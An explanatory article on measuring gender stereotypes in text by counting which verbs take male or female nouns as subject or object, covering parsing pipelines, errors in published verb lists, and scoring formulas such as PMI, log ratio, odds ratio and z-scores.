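# Measuring gender stereotypes through verb–noun co-occurrence: method, thresholds and limits

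## What the method measures and where it came from

Verb–noun co-occurrence analysis measures how differently a body of text portrays women and men. Researchers take a large collection of sentences, find the verbs that have a word for a male or female person as subject or object, and count them. They then look for verbs that occur with one gender more often than expected from the overall frequency of male and female words. Many readers treat the verbs most strongly associated with one gender as traces of gender stereotypes. Linguists developed the method to study human writing, and researchers now also use it to check the text that AI language models are trained on.

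Three short sentences are enough to show what goes into the count.

| Sentence | Verb | Gendered word | Role | Adds one to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman wept. | weep | woman | subject | female subjects of "weep" |
| They praised the king. | praise | king | object | male objects of "praise" |
| She thanked her uncle. | thank | she | subject | female subjects of "thank" |
| | thank | uncle | object | male objects of "thank" |

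The method measures what people say about men and women, regardless of who is speaking or writing. It does not count "they", because the word leaves gender open. Many computational studies of gender and language instead compare what men and women say, which is easier because the researcher needs to know only the speaker's gender.

A program called a parser sorts words into grammatical roles. It produces a dependency parse, an automatic analysis of a sentence that links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link. In "They praised the king", the parser links both "king" and "they" to "praised", labeling "king" as the direct object (dobj) and "they" as the subject (nsubj). A verb and its subject form a subject pair, and a verb and its direct object form an object pair. Researchers count the two kinds of pair separately because a text that shows a woman praising someone portrays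 her differently from one that shows her being praised.

Before counting, the program reduces each word to its lemma, the dictionary form, so that "wept", "weeps" and "weeping" all count as "weep". It treats nouns similarly. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (2019), the study behind the best-known verb lists, Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues turned "stewardesses" into the genderless lemma "steward" plus two tags, one for female and one for plural. "Steward" and "stewardess" then differ only in the gender tag, which is the basis for the comparison.

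Here, a gendered noun is a noun or pronoun whose meaning marks its referent as male or female, such as "uncle", "actress" or "she". This has little to do with grammatical gender, the class that languages such as German and French assign to every noun, including nouns for things. In German, the word for spoon is masculine and the word for fork is feminine, while the ordinary word for girl, *Mädchen*, is neuter. Counting verbs by grammatical class would therefore include many verbs used with objects rather than people. This problem mostly doesn't arise in English, which is one reason the method has been easiest to apply there.

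Raw counts are misleading because most collections of text mention men far more than women. In the books that Hoyle and colleagues used, male nouns outnumber female ones by about two to one. So the researcher needs a baseline, the rate at which a verb would occur if gender made no difference. Suppose a collection contains two million male subjects and one million female subjects. A verb unaffected by gender should then have about two male subjects for every female one. If "weep" has a thousand of each, women in this text weep at twice the rate of men, even though the counts are equal. A verb's deviation is the gap between its rate with one gender and the baseline, and researchers can use it to rank verbs from largest deviation to smallest.

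Hoyle and colleagues explain the idea with adjectives. "Baltimorean" should modify "man" and "woman" about equally often, after adjusting for how common the two nouns are. "Pregnant" almost always describes women, a huge deviation that they call arguably benign because women bear children. They contrast it with "brilliant", which people apply less often to female professors than to male ones. Counts alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because they give the size and direction of a difference but not its cause.

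### The text and the model

A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting words. During training, a program feeds it passages from a huge collection called the training text. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The program compares this prediction with the word that does come next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the right word would have had a slightly higher probability. It repeats this a huge number of times. If "wept" follows "she" at a higher rate than it follows "he", a model that predicts the text well will, other things being equal, give "wept" a higher probability after "she", even though nobody wrote a rule about women and weeping. Auditors look at the training text because such a pattern would most likely come from there, and because they can examine it before anyone pays for a training run, when it can still be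 filtered or rebalanced.

A skew in a text and a skew in a language model are separate findings. Counting verb–noun pairs can show whether what people wrote is skewed. Testing the model requires running it, for example by giving it sentences to complete and recording which verbs it produces most often after "he" and after "she". Inferring one skew from the other requires further evidence, because the model learns from far more than isolated pairs. Its developers also usually put it through post-training, a later stage that uses instructions, preferences or rewards to shape how it answers. In addition, the collection a researcher counted may not closely resemble the one from which a given model learned.

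Hoyle and colleagues distinguish their work from research that aims to reduce bias in the output of deployed systems. They describe their questions as sociolinguistic, about how people use language. Their lists are findings about books, though others might use them less carefully.

### From sorted lines to parsed corpora

The method came from corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of real text, called corpora. One of the field's basic tools is a list of a word's collocates, the words that regularly appear near it. The collocates of "man" and "woman" were a natural comparison to make.

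According to Lancaster University's *Corpora and Sociolinguistics*, the linguist Kjellmer made an early attempt to compare the grammatical roles of men and women in 1986. The study used two general collections, the Brown corpus of American English and the LOB corpus of British English. Kjellmer expected "woman" to be less "active" than "man", meaning more often the object of a verb and less often its subject, but the ratio of subjects to objects was similar for men and women.

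Gesuato (2003), in *The company women and men keep*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion by reading lines instead of tallying roles. Gesuato drew samples of 100 lines from the Cobuild corpus for phrases such as "girl who" and "men who", and judged whether the person in each line acts or only undergoes or experiences something. The person was acted on or in some state in 157 of the 200 lines for "woman" and "women", and in 159 of the 200 for "girl" and "girls". Men took an active part in 97 of their 200 lines and boys in 99 of theirs. Because Gesuato reports passive lines for one sex and active lines for the other, one set of figures has to be subtracted from 200 before the two can be compared. The gap is wide, though the samples are small and the sorting rests on one reader's judgment.

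The two results are compatible. In "a girl who was raped and strangled", one of Gesuato's lines, the girl is a grammatical subject but not an agent. A bare tally of subjects and objects, like Kjellmer's, would group her with a girl who wins a race. The verb, and here its passive form, distinguishes the two. A count meant to measure portrayal therefore has to record which verb goes with which role, and for most verbs that takes far more text than one person can read.

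Software made this method practical. In *Sketching words*, Kilgarriff and Tugwell described the Word Sketch, a tool for dictionary makers that uses a grammar and a parser to produce separate lists of a word's subjects, objects and so on. Older tools produced what they call "a single grammatically blind list". In *Investigating the Collocational Behaviour of MAN and WOMAN in the BNC*, Pearce (2008) used its successor, Sketch Engine, to study the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words. Pearce concluded that the collocates of "man" suggest competitiveness, rationality, aggression and dominance, and those of "woman" suggest emotional excess, physical weakness and subordination. "Hysterical" and "weeping" appeared as collocates of "woman" only.

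In 2016, Cathrine Norberg compared words for boys and girls in the New Model Corpus, which also has 100 million words. Moon (2014), in *From gorgeous to grumpy*, used the 450-million-word Bank of English to find which adjectives go with young and old men and women. Much of this literature concerned adjectives, and verbs got less attention.

Much of the work was still manual, and some of it had to be, because only the surrounding line shows how a phrase is being used. *‘Medical Men’ and ‘Mad Women’* (2017) examined the adjectives that come directly before "man" and "woman" in the British National Corpus. There, "well woman" referred to health services for women, and "invisible man" to Ralph Ellison's novel. In "early man" and "primitive man", the noun means humanity rather than males, an ambiguity that the linguist Holmes had pointed out in 1994.

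The same study shows what goes wrong without a baseline. It compared the hundred most frequent adjectives for each noun. "Stupid" was on the list for "woman", with 18 occurrences, but not on the list for "man", although a direct search for "stupid man" also found 18. This happened because the hundredth adjective for "man" had 25 occurrences, while the list for "woman" included adjectives with only 10. It would probably be wrong to conclude from the lists that only women are called stupid, or from the raw counts that both are called stupid equally often. If "man" is the more common noun, as the cutoffs imply, 18 occurrences each means a somewhat higher rate for women.

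By the 2010s, linguists themselves were complaining about the lack of measurement. Introducing a special issue of *Gender and Language* in 2013, Paul Baker observed that almost 40% of the articles in the journal's early issues used the word "corpus", mostly to mean "data set". He added that their authors had tended to work "by hand and eye methods alone".

Hoyle and colleagues noted that earlier studies usually took one pair of nouns, such as "boy" and "girl", and reported the top collocates of one that were not also collocates of the other. This method can leave out a verb that is common with both nouns but far more common with "girl", and its findings about boys and girls may not hold for uncles and aunts. To make claims about gendered nouns in general, Hoyle and colleagues pooled 22 pairs, including "man" and "woman" and "wizard" and "witch", along with the pronouns "he" and "she", and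 fitted a single statistical model to counts from 11 billion words of parsed books. At that scale, nobody checks whether each "man" means a male person or the human race.

### Why the grammatical link matters

A simpler procedure would skip the parser and count every word near a gendered noun. Linguists often use a window of four or five words on either side. In "The woman wept and the king left", both verbs fall within five words of both nouns, so a five-word window wrongly pairs king with weep and woman with leave. A correct parse yields only woman–weep and king–leave. A window that ignores word order also gives the same counts for "The king praised the woman" and "The woman praised the king".

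*The Cinderella Complex* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) examined the five words before and the five words after each mention of a leading character's name in 6,087 film synopses, and did the same for film scripts and books. In all three collections, verbs made up a larger share of the words around male names than around female names, which the study summarizes as "Men act and women appear". The counts don't fully support that summary, because a verb near a hero's name may describe something the villain does, possibly to the hero. The higher share of verbs near male names suggests that men act more, but confirming this requires linking each verb to its subject.

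The other common alternative is the word vector, or word embedding, a list of numbers that a program assigns to each word based on the contexts in which it appears, so that words with similar contexts end up close together. A researcher can then measure whether "weep" is closer to "she" or to "he". Goodhew, Reynolds and colleagues (2021) took this general approach in *The Content of Gender Stereotypes Embedded in Language Use*, using an older technique, Latent Semantic Analysis, to score similarity of meaning. Vectors have an advantage over counts because they can relate two words that seldom or never share a sentence, which helps with rare words, and can pick up associations that run through whole topics as well as single clauses.

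Scores from word embeddings are not directly tied to particular sentences. Two words can have similar vectors because both occur near a third word. Hoyle and colleagues' main objection is that an adjective or verb can align closely with the direction from "he" to "she" without ever describing a man or woman in the underlying text. The vectors may also come from a different text than the one under study. Xu and colleagues scored the happiness of each word in a synopsis using vectors pretrained on Google News, so the scores carry patterns of news writing into the analysis of stories. These scores correlated moderately with human ratings (0.53).

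A set of word vectors is itself a small trained model, so a skew in it belongs under the question about models. A count of verbs and their subjects describes the text directly. If the researcher has kept the novels in a collection, someone who doubts that women weep so often in them can find the sentences and read them.

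## From parsed sentences to verb counts

Several programs run in sequence to produce a verb count, and errors in one carry over to the next. The table shows each step from text to count for the sentence "The queen thanked the waiters and wept".

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose and clean the text | The words of the sentence, read from a scanned page |
| Tag each word | queen: singular noun; thanked: past-tense verb; waiters: plural noun; wept: past-tense verb |
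| Parse | "queen" is the nsubj of "thanked"; "waiters" is its dobj; "wept" hangs from "thanked" as a conjunct |
| Match the noun list | queen: female; waiters: male |
| Keep subject and object pairs | thanked–queen (nsubj); thanked–waiters (dobj) |
| Lemmatize | thank–KING (female, singular); thank–WAITER (male, plural) |
| Count | One more female subject and one more male object of "thank" |

"Queen" becomes KING just as "stewardesses" became "steward" in the study by Hoyle and colleagues.

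The queen's weeping is not counted because each word in a basic dependency tree depends on only one other word, so "queen" can be the subject of "thanked" or of "wept" but not of both. Relative clauses cause a similar loss. In "the girl who wept", the subject of "wept" is "who", which is not on any list of gendered nouns, so the lines beginning "girl who" that Gesuato read by hand would mostly add nothing to the count. In "She wanted to weep", the tree makes "she" the subject of "wanted" only. Some pipelines recover some of these lost subjects. *The blame game* (2023), which examines how people assign blame on social media, also accepts the label xsubj, which would make "she" the subject of "weep" as well.

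### The parsed books

The best-known verb lists were built from a corpus that other people had already parsed. For *A Dataset of Syntactic-Ngrams over Time from a Very Large Corpus*, Goldberg and Orwant (2013) processed 3,473,595 English books from Google's scanning project. The books date from 1520 to 2008, though most of the text is from after 1800. They contain 17.6 billion sentences, with 345 billion words and punctuation marks, and about a quarter of them are fiction. Goldberg and Orwant skipped sentences of more than 60 words and pages with more than 600 white spaces, which usually indicate a bad scan or something other than prose.

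Hoyle and colleagues put this corpus at 11 billion words, about a thirtieth of the original figure, without explaining the difference. Goldberg and Orwant's release contains just over 10 billion distinct items, so the 11 billion may be a count of items rather than words.

Their shift-reduce parser reads a sentence from left to right and at each point either links two words or reads on. It kept the eight best partial analyses rather than only one. It labelled the links using the "basic" version of Stanford dependencies, which includes nsubj and dobj. It was trained on hand-annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the Brown corpus and a collection of questions, a narrow range of text for a parser that was then used on sermons and novels from several centuries.

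Goldberg and Orwant released fragments of the parse trees, each with a count for every year, rather than the parsed sentences themselves. Verb counts use the fragments called "arcs", which consist of two content words and the labeled link between them. The release contains 919 million distinct arcs. *Syntactic Ngrams over Time* (Goldberg, 2013) presented it as a way to model how the meanings of English words change, so it was a general resource, not built for studying gender. Hoyle and colleagues pooled the years and obtained roughly 41 million subject pairs, 14 million object pairs and 37 million noun–adjective pairs.

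The release leaves out any fragment that occurs fewer than ten times in the whole corpus. This threshold applies to word forms before lemmatization, so if "waitress wept" and "waitresses wept" each occurred nine times, both would be left out, although the lemma pair occurred eighteen times. The threshold removes a larger share of the data for the rarer gender. Suppose a verb occurs 16 times with "uncle" and 8 times with "aunt", in a corpus where male nouns are twice as common. The verb doesn't deviate from the corpus ratio, but the release keeps only the "uncle" pair, so the verb looks exclusively male. With 23 nouns pooled, this should matter little for common verbs and more for rare ones.

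Goldberg and Orwant published no accuracy figure for the parsing, reasoning that no single number could describe so varied a collection. They believed most of the output was correct but expected "a fair share of annotation errors". Parsers can be less accurate on text unlike their training data. In *Web-scale Surface and Syntactic n-gram Features for Dependency Parsing*, Ng, Bansal and Curran (2015) trained their own parser on newspaper text, and it attached 91.7% of words correctly in other newspaper text but only 83.8% in text from the web.

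Ng and colleagues then gave their parser counts from the parsed books as extra evidence. Its accuracy on web text rose to 84.8%, so the counts carry information about grammar. But they thought the counts "almost certainly include substantial parser and OCR errors" (OCR is software that turns scanned pages into text). They added that nobody can sort those errors into types, because the full parse trees are missing. Someone who doubts an entry in the verb lists therefore can't use this corpus to look up the sentences behind it.

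### The noun list

Hoyle and colleagues' list has 23 rows. All but the last also include plurals.

| Kind | Pairs |
|---|---|
| General | man/woman, boy/girl |
| Family | father/mother, son/daughter, brother/sister, husband/wife, uncle/aunt, nephew/niece |
| Rank | emperor/empress, king/queen, prince/princess, duke/duchess, lord/lady, knight/dame |
| Occupation | waiter/waitress, actor/actress, policeman/policewoman, postman/postwoman, steward/stewardess |
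| Religion and story | god/goddess, hero/heroine, wizard/witch |
| Pronoun | he/she |

The list includes only occupations whose English names differ by gender, so it has emperors and dukes but not doctors, farmers or servants. Including "god" and "king" also adds verbs of worship and government. Some paired words are used differently. In English novels, "lady" often means any respectable woman, while "lord" is a title or a name for God. The printed list also gives the plural of "hero" as "heros". If the program matched that spelling exactly, it would have counted "heroines" but missed nearly every instance of "heroes".

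Male nouns total 62.7 million and female nouns 30.2 million. Most of the gap comes from one row, in which "man" and "men" contribute 39.9 million and "woman" and "women" 11.5 million. Without that row, the totals are 22.8 million and 18.7 million, and the ratio falls from two to one to about 1.2 to one. Some of those 39.9 million must be "man" in the sense of humanity, so the word with the most influence on the male total is also the least reliable reference to males.

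The same tally suggests that the pronouns most likely contributed little or nothing to the published lists, even though they are in the list of nouns. Its two totals add up to 92.9 million, and the adjective, subject and object pairs add up to about 92 million, so it probably counts each noun once for every pair it enters. It gives separate figures for six male nouns and combines the other 17 rows, from "brother" to "he", into a remainder of 6.8 million. But "he" is far more common in English books than "man", and Goldberg and Orwant's corpus includes it. A count that included every "he said" and "he went" could not leave so small a remainder.

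### Pronouns, names and "they"

Leaving out pronouns changes which sentences the researcher measures. A novelist introduces "a young woman" once and then calls her "she" for pages, so the subject of most of her actions is the pronoun. Counting only nouns therefore gives more weight to first appearances, minor characters and general remarks about what women do. Adding pronouns captures the main action, but they are so common that they can dominate the totals over the other 22 rows. Object pronouns are counted only if the lemmatizer converts them to the subject form, as when "him" in "They praised him" becomes "he".

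The list has no first names, so "Elizabeth wept" isn't counted for either gender. Including them means assigning a gender to each name. In *Women's Syntactic Resilience and Men's Grammatical Luck*, Garimella, Banea and colleagues (2019) did this for the journalists behind 1,006 *Wall Street Journal* articles, using one list of names from Facebook profiles and another from American baby-name records. Both lists gave the same gender for 987 articles. The researchers checked the other 19 by hand and discarded five because the byline had only an initial. Such lists would probably work less well on books from earlier centuries, and a novel that calls its heroine "Miss Bennet" also needs a rule for titles.

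A different approach is coreference resolution, in which a program works out which expressions refer to the same person. It can connect "she" to "my mother", or find that a particular "they" means two sisters. *The blame game* uses it on a post in which "my mother" does not give something and "she" calls the writer. The program links the two expressions and adds a record in which "my mother" does the calling, but also keeps the original record with "she". That suits a study of individual people, but a gender count built this way would need to avoid counting the same call twice.

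Coreference resolution needs the surrounding text, which Goldberg and Orwant's corpus of fragments lacks. Even with that text, the tools miss a lot. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019), which studied online #MeToo stories, compared its software with human readers on ten articles. The readers found 28 people or other entities mentioned at least three times, and the software found four.

*Riveter* (Antoniak, Field and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit that packages these steps for other researchers. The toolkit parses a text, finds the people in it, links the expressions that refer to each person, and extracts who did what to whom. It then looks up each verb in a lexicon of scores for how much power or agency the verb implies, whereas Hoyle and colleagues calculate a deviation. It can also group people by pronoun, so that all the verbs for "she" form one set and all those for "they" form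 another.

Neugarten (2025), in *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction*, tested Riveter on 745 stories. Neugarten left out stories longer than 10,000 words because coreference errors increase with length. In a sample of 100 stories in which Riveter had found a "they" group, the word always referred to several people or things. A researcher studying characters who use singular "they" therefore can't rely on the verbs in that group alone.

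*Framing War Across Languages* (2026) applies Riveter to Wikipedia's accounts of wars and includes a check that many studies omit. Native speakers of English, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese each judged 50 of the extracted subject–verb–object triples. Agreement on power and agency did not differ significantly between languages, but agreement on sentiment was less consistent. Fifty triples per language are enough to detect a pipeline that fails badly in one language, but too few to measure how often it gets a particular verb wrong.

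### Passives, negation and word senses

In "She was persecuted", the woman is the grammatical subject and the victim. Parsers that use Stanford labels mark her as nsubjpass, a passive subject. The passive-finding tool PassivePy, for instance, gives this label to "She" in "She has been killed", an example on its page in PyPI, the Python package index. A researcher can handle such subjects in three ways. The first is to keep only nsubj and dobj, the two labels that Hoyle and colleagues name, which drops the woman from the count. The second is to count nsubjpass as a kind of subject, as *The blame game* does, which puts her in the same column as a woman who persecutes someone. The third is to move her to the object column, where "They persecuted her" would also put her. The third makes the most sense for a study of portrayal, because the two sentences describe the same event and dropping passives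 discards the lines in which Gesuato found women acted upon.

The labels have changed since 2013. Universal Dependencies, the scheme now in wide use, has obj instead of dobj and nsubj:pass instead of nsubjpass. *Swap distance minimization shapes the order of subject, object and verb* (2026) extracts subjects and objects from annotated sentences in many languages and counts subtypes such as nsubj:pass as subjects. An old script run on a new parser's output would find no direct objects. A script that accepts every label beginning with "nsubj" would count victims who are the subjects of passive verbs as agents, without any warning.

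Negation is easier to handle, but it is also easy to overlook. Goldberg and Orwant treat "not" as a functional marker, a word that modifies meaning but carries none of its own, and keep it only in the "extended" versions of their fragments. In the plain version, "Men do not cry" adds one to the count of male subjects for "cry", so a sentence that states a stereotype counts as evidence against it. The plain version also drops words such as "should" and "will", so "Women should obey" is counted as women obeying. *The blame game* attaches "not" to the verb, which preserves the meaning but splits the counts between entries such as "give" and "not give".

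Verbs with several senses are harder, because the grammar may be identical for each sense. Neugarten's example is "shake", which has a subject and an object in both "He shakes his head" and "He shakes her violently", although only the second describes force used on another person. Riveter also merged "he" and "his head" into one entity, then raised that entity's power score for doing the shaking and lowered it for being shaken. Neugarten compared Riveter's scores for one 551-word story with a close reading and accepted 89% of the agency scores but only 57% of the power scores. These figures do not give a general error rate, because the story was a deliberately hard case, full of metaphor, and only one reader judged the scores.

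### Errors in the published lists

Hoyle and colleagues printed the 25 verbs with the largest deviations for each gender, role and sentiment, and some of the entries can't be right. For example, "gentle" and "brave" are listed as positive verbs that take men as objects, but the usual objects of these verbs are things like horses and storms. The tagger probably labelled the adjective in "brave men" as a verb, and the parser then made "men" its object. This explanation and the others below are inferred from the lists, because the corpus contains no sentences to check.

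The lists of verbs with female objects include "exclaim", "weep", "scream" and "cry", which do not normally take a person as their object. Novels often use phrases such as "cried the woman" and "exclaimed the lady", in which the subject follows the verb, in the usual position of the object. A parser that relies on position would label the woman as the object. In that case, the association between women and crying may be real even though the grammatical role is wrong. Three of the 25 negative verbs in the object list probably describe what women themselves do, so the list would mislead a reader who takes it as a record of what people do to women.

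This error can produce a gendered result even if the parser makes it equally often with male and female nouns. Misreading "said the man" would not put "say" high on the list, because "say" is common for everyone, whereas "scream" reaches the list because writers use it more of women. The corresponding list of negative verbs with male objects contains no verb of crying out or weeping.

"Persecute" ranks highest among the negative verbs with female subjects, with a score of 2.1, and has the same score among the negative verbs with female objects. It seems unlikely that books would portray women equally notably as persecutors and as victims. The parser probably mislabeled some passives, or phrases such as "women persecuted for their faith", as ordinary subject pairs.

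Other entries suggest lemmatizer errors. The neutral verbs with female objects include both "see" and "saw", and those with female subjects include both "fall" and "fell". "Saw" and "fell" can also mean cutting timber, but here they are almost certainly past tenses that the program failed to convert. "Bore" appears as a negative verb with male objects, which could mean that men are easily bored, or that many women in these books "bore a son". "Found" is on the male subject list and "find" is on the female one. These may be two different verbs, with "found" used as in "found a city", or they may be the past and present tenses of "find", wrongly counted as separate verbs.

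Scanning also seems to have introduced errors. "Gi" appears as a verb for both genders and may be a piece of "give" broken at the end of a line. "Fee", listed for women, may be "see" in an old typeface whose long *s* looks like an *f*. Ng and colleagues mention changing typography as a possible source of false counts in Google's books.

Newer tools could remove many of these entries. *A Scalable Pipeline for Estimating Verb Frame Frequencies Using Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the parser with a language model. The prompt contains a sentence and a target verb, with instructions to isolate the clause and identify the verb's subject and other arguments. The model must return "NA" if the word is not used as a verb, which should remove "brave men". Running such a model over 17.6 billion sentences would take far more computing power than running a parser. A model with its own gender associations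 might also resolve doubtful sentences in line with them, adding to the skew the researcher is trying to measure.

### Accuracy and the author's gender

Parsing errors would be a more serious problem if they were more common for one gender than the other. Garimella and colleagues appeared to find such a difference, though by the gender of the writer. They labeled the *Wall Street Journal* articles by the author's gender, trained a parser called SyntaxNet on sentences by women, on sentences by men and on a mixture, and tested each version on both groups. On sentences by men, the parser trained on men was the most accurate, correctly attaching and labeling 83.21% of words, and the one trained on women was the least accurate, at 81.15%. On sentences by women, all three versions scored between 83.12% and 83.46%, with the mixture slightly ahead. Garimella and colleagues concluded that women's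 syntax is "resilient" and that men had been lucky that most of the training articles were by men.

Go and Falenska (2024), in *Is there Gender Bias in Dependency Parsing?*, did not reproduce this result. They repeated the experiment six times with different random starting points and added significance tests, a second type of parser and a set of German newspaper sentences. In English, the parser trained on women's sentences now did best on women's sentences, and the parser trained on the mixture did best on men's, by 0.03 points. One of the two German experiments partly resembled the original pattern, but the key differences were not statistically significant. SyntaxNet had become impractical to run, so Go and Falenska rebuilt its design in newer software, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

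They also found a flaw that does not depend on the tool. Garimella and colleagues had three times as many articles by men as by women, so they selected a subset of the men's sentences to match the women's in number and approximate length. When no sentence of suitable length remained, the procedure took the next one from a list sorted from longest to shortest. Before this selection, the men's sentences were on average 0.24 words shorter than the women's. Afterwards, they were 3.19 words longer. Longer sentences are harder to parse, which explains why every version of the parser in the repeated experiment did worse on the men's sentences. The imbalance is visible in the original paper's figures, where 7,282 sentences by men contain 15% more words than the same number by women.

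Both experiments concern the writer's gender. Neither tested whether parsers make more mistakes in sentences about women, the kind of error that would distort a verb count.

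## Scoring how far a verb departs from the baseline

Once the counts exist, the researcher has to turn each verb's two counts into one number and sort the verbs by it. Several formulas are in common use, and they can put the same verbs in opposite orders. A small invented table is enough to show this. Suppose a parsed collection contains 600,000 subject pairs with male nouns and 300,000 with female nouns, about the same imbalance as in the books that Hoyle and colleagues used. Three of its verbs have these counts:

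| Verb | Male subjects | Female subjects | Per 100,000 male pairs | Per 100,000 female pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fight | 1,200 | 200 | 200 | 66.7 |
| weep | 300 | 600 | 50 | 200 |
| swoon | 1 | 5 | 0.17 | 1.67 |

In the formulas below, m and f are a verb's male and female counts, and n is their sum. M and F are the totals for all verbs (600,000 and 300,000), and N is their sum.

The crudest score is one count minus the other. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses it to list the words that distinguish the language model Llama 3.3's messages in a female condition from those in a male condition. "Dear" occurs 12 times in the female set and once in the male set, and "believe" occurs 26 and 15 times. Both score 11, although "dear" is twelve times as common in the female set and "believe" is less than twice as common.

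Subtracting counts works less well when one side has more text. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, compared what Democrats and Republicans said about abortion in the US Senate. Subtracting counts classed "the", "of" and "and" as Republican words because Republicans had spoken more. Subtracting rates corrects for the difference in the amount of text but still ranks very common words highest. By that measure, the most Democratic word in the Senate speeches was "to".

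### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were independent. For a verb and female nouns, the formula is

PMI(verb, women) = ln [ P(verb and female noun) / ( P(verb) × P(female noun) ) ]

where P is a share of all 900,000 pairs and ln is the natural logarithm. "Weep" accounts for 900 of the pairs, and a third of all pairs have a female noun. If gender made no difference, about 300 of the 900 would have a female subject. The table has 600, twice as many, and the logarithm of 2 is 0.69. "Swoon" should have two female subjects and has five, which is 2.5 times as many and gives a PMI of 0.92. "Fight" should have 467 and has 200, so its PMI for women is −0.85. Its PMI for men is 0.25.

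PMI was borrowed from information theory. In *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990), Church and Hanks proposed it as a tool for dictionary makers. They used base-2 logarithms, which make every score about 1.44 times larger than natural logarithms would. They also described how Donald Hindle applied it to parsed text. His parser had found about 4.1 million subject–verb–object triples in a year of Associated Press news. "Disconnect" was the verb in 84 of them and "telephone" was the object in 481. The two occurred together seven times, compared with about 0.01 times expected by chance, which gives a score of 9.48.

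The same work contains an early example of the measure's main weakness, which is that scores become unstable when counts are very small. In a list of things people drink, "martinis" came first with a score of 12.6, based on three occurrences. "Water" was the most frequent object on the list, with 43 occurrences, but came second to last with a score of 7.2. Church and Hanks warned of this instability and said they would ignore pairs seen five times or fewer, but the drinks list includes pairs seen two or three times.

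PMI is unstable for verbs with few subjects, such as "swoon". If one of its five women had been a man, its PMI for women would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.69, the same as for "weep". One sentence among 900,000 pairs therefore decides whether "swoon" ranks above "weep". Moving the PMI of "weep" as far would require changing the gender of many dozens of subjects.

PMI also underlies the best-known verb lists. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, Hoyle and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their model ranks verbs in the same order as PMI.

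### The log ratio and the odds ratio

The log ratio compares the two genders directly. It is the logarithm of a verb's rate with female nouns divided by its rate with male nouns:

log ratio = ln [ (f / F) / (m / M) ]

In the table, "weep" occurs with women at four times the rate it does with men, and "swoon" at ten times the rate, so their log ratios are 1.39 and 2.30. "Fight" has a rate ratio of one third and a log ratio of −1.10. A verb three times as common with women would have a log ratio of +1.10, so the logarithm gives equal departures in opposite directions scores of the same size. The plain ratios, 3 and 0.33, make those departures look unequal.

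Corpus linguists usually take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so each additional point means the ratio has doubled. On this scale, "weep" scores 2.0 and "swoon" 3.3. Andrew Hardie introduced the score to the search tool CQPweb in *Log Ratio*, a post from CASS, a corpus research center at Lancaster University. He presented it as a better way to rank keywords than log-likelihood, the usual statistic.

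The log ratio and PMI are closely related. As Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, point out, subtracting a word's PMI for men from its PMI for women gives exactly the log ratio, because the word's overall frequency cancels out. For "weep" that is 0.69 minus −0.69, or 1.39. They favor this score over word vectors partly because a reader can turn it back into a plain statement about the text. "Nurse" scored 1.32 in their copy of Wikipedia, which means that it was 3.7 times as likely to occur near a female word as near a male one. (They counted words within a window rather than grammatical pairs.)

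If the researcher computes PMI from gendered nouns alone, as here, PMI and the log ratio also rank verbs in the same order, since both rise with the female share of a verb's subjects. But they space the verbs differently. PMI is only slightly higher for a verb whose subjects are 99% female than for one whose subjects are 90% female (1.09 versus 0.99), while the log ratio is much higher (5.29 versus 2.89).

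The odds ratio is a near relative that divides the count for a verb by the count for all other verbs, instead of by the total:

odds ratio = [ f / (F − f) ] / [ m / (M − m) ]

For "weep", the odds ratio is 4.006 and the rate ratio is 4. The two ratios are nearly equal unless a verb accounts for a large share of the text. If "say" had 57,000 male and 33,000 female subjects, its rate ratio would be 1.16 and its odds ratio 1.18. Because the ratios are so close, Valentini and colleagues use the standard statistical tests for odds ratios.

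Neither ratio works when a count is zero. A verb with three female subjects and no male ones has an infinite ratio, which would place it above every verb that occurs with both genders. Monroe and colleagues tried the usual remedies on the Senate speeches. When they left the infinite scores in, the lists consisted of words that only one party had used, such as "bankruptcy" for Democrats. When they dropped those words, "treaty" led the Democratic list and "perfect" the Republican one. Ratios that were finite to begin with also gave odd results. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, a larger ratio than the 5.4 for "baby" and its variants.

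Another common remedy is to add a small number to every count. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) adds one in its audit of persuasive messages that language models wrote for men and women. In its worked example, "driven" occurs 25 times among 500 counted words in the male messages and 10 times among 600 in the female ones. The paper gives the smoothed odds ratio as about 2.47, but the fractions it prints come to 2.93. The slip doesn't change the direction of the result, though it would matter in a ranked list.

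Adding one to both counts of "swoon" lowers its rate ratio from 10 to about 6, while the same addition leaves "weep" almost exactly at 4. This is the right kind of correction, but it skews the ratio when the groups differ in size. A verb with two male subjects and one female subject matches the baseline in this collection, but after the addition it has three and two and appears a third more common with women. Equal additions therefore push rare verbs toward the gender with less text, which in most collections is women. Adding twice as much to the male count as to the female count would avoid this in this collection.

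### The binomial z-score

PMI and the log ratio describe the size of a difference. A z-score describes how surprising the difference would be if gender had nothing to do with it. Suppose that each of the 900 subjects of "weep" got its gender from a random draw with a one-in-three chance of being female. The average result would be 300 women. Chance would move the result up or down, typically by one standard deviation, which for such draws is the square root of 900 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 14.1. The observed 600 is 300 above the average, which is 21.2 standard deviations. In general,

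z = (f − np) / √( np(1 − p) )

where p is the female share of all pairs, F / N. For "swoon" the expected count is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.15, so five women give a z-score of only 2.6.

| Verb | PMI for women | Rate ratio, women to men | Log ratio | z-score for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fight | −0.85 | 0.33 | −1.10 | −15.1 |
| weep | 0.69 | 4 | 1.39 | 21.2 |
| swoon | 0.92 | 10 | 2.30 | 2.6 |

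In the same text, "swoon" is the most female verb by PMI and by either ratio, while "weep" is the most female by z-score. This is because there is far more evidence for the skew of "weep", although the estimated skew of "swoon" is larger.

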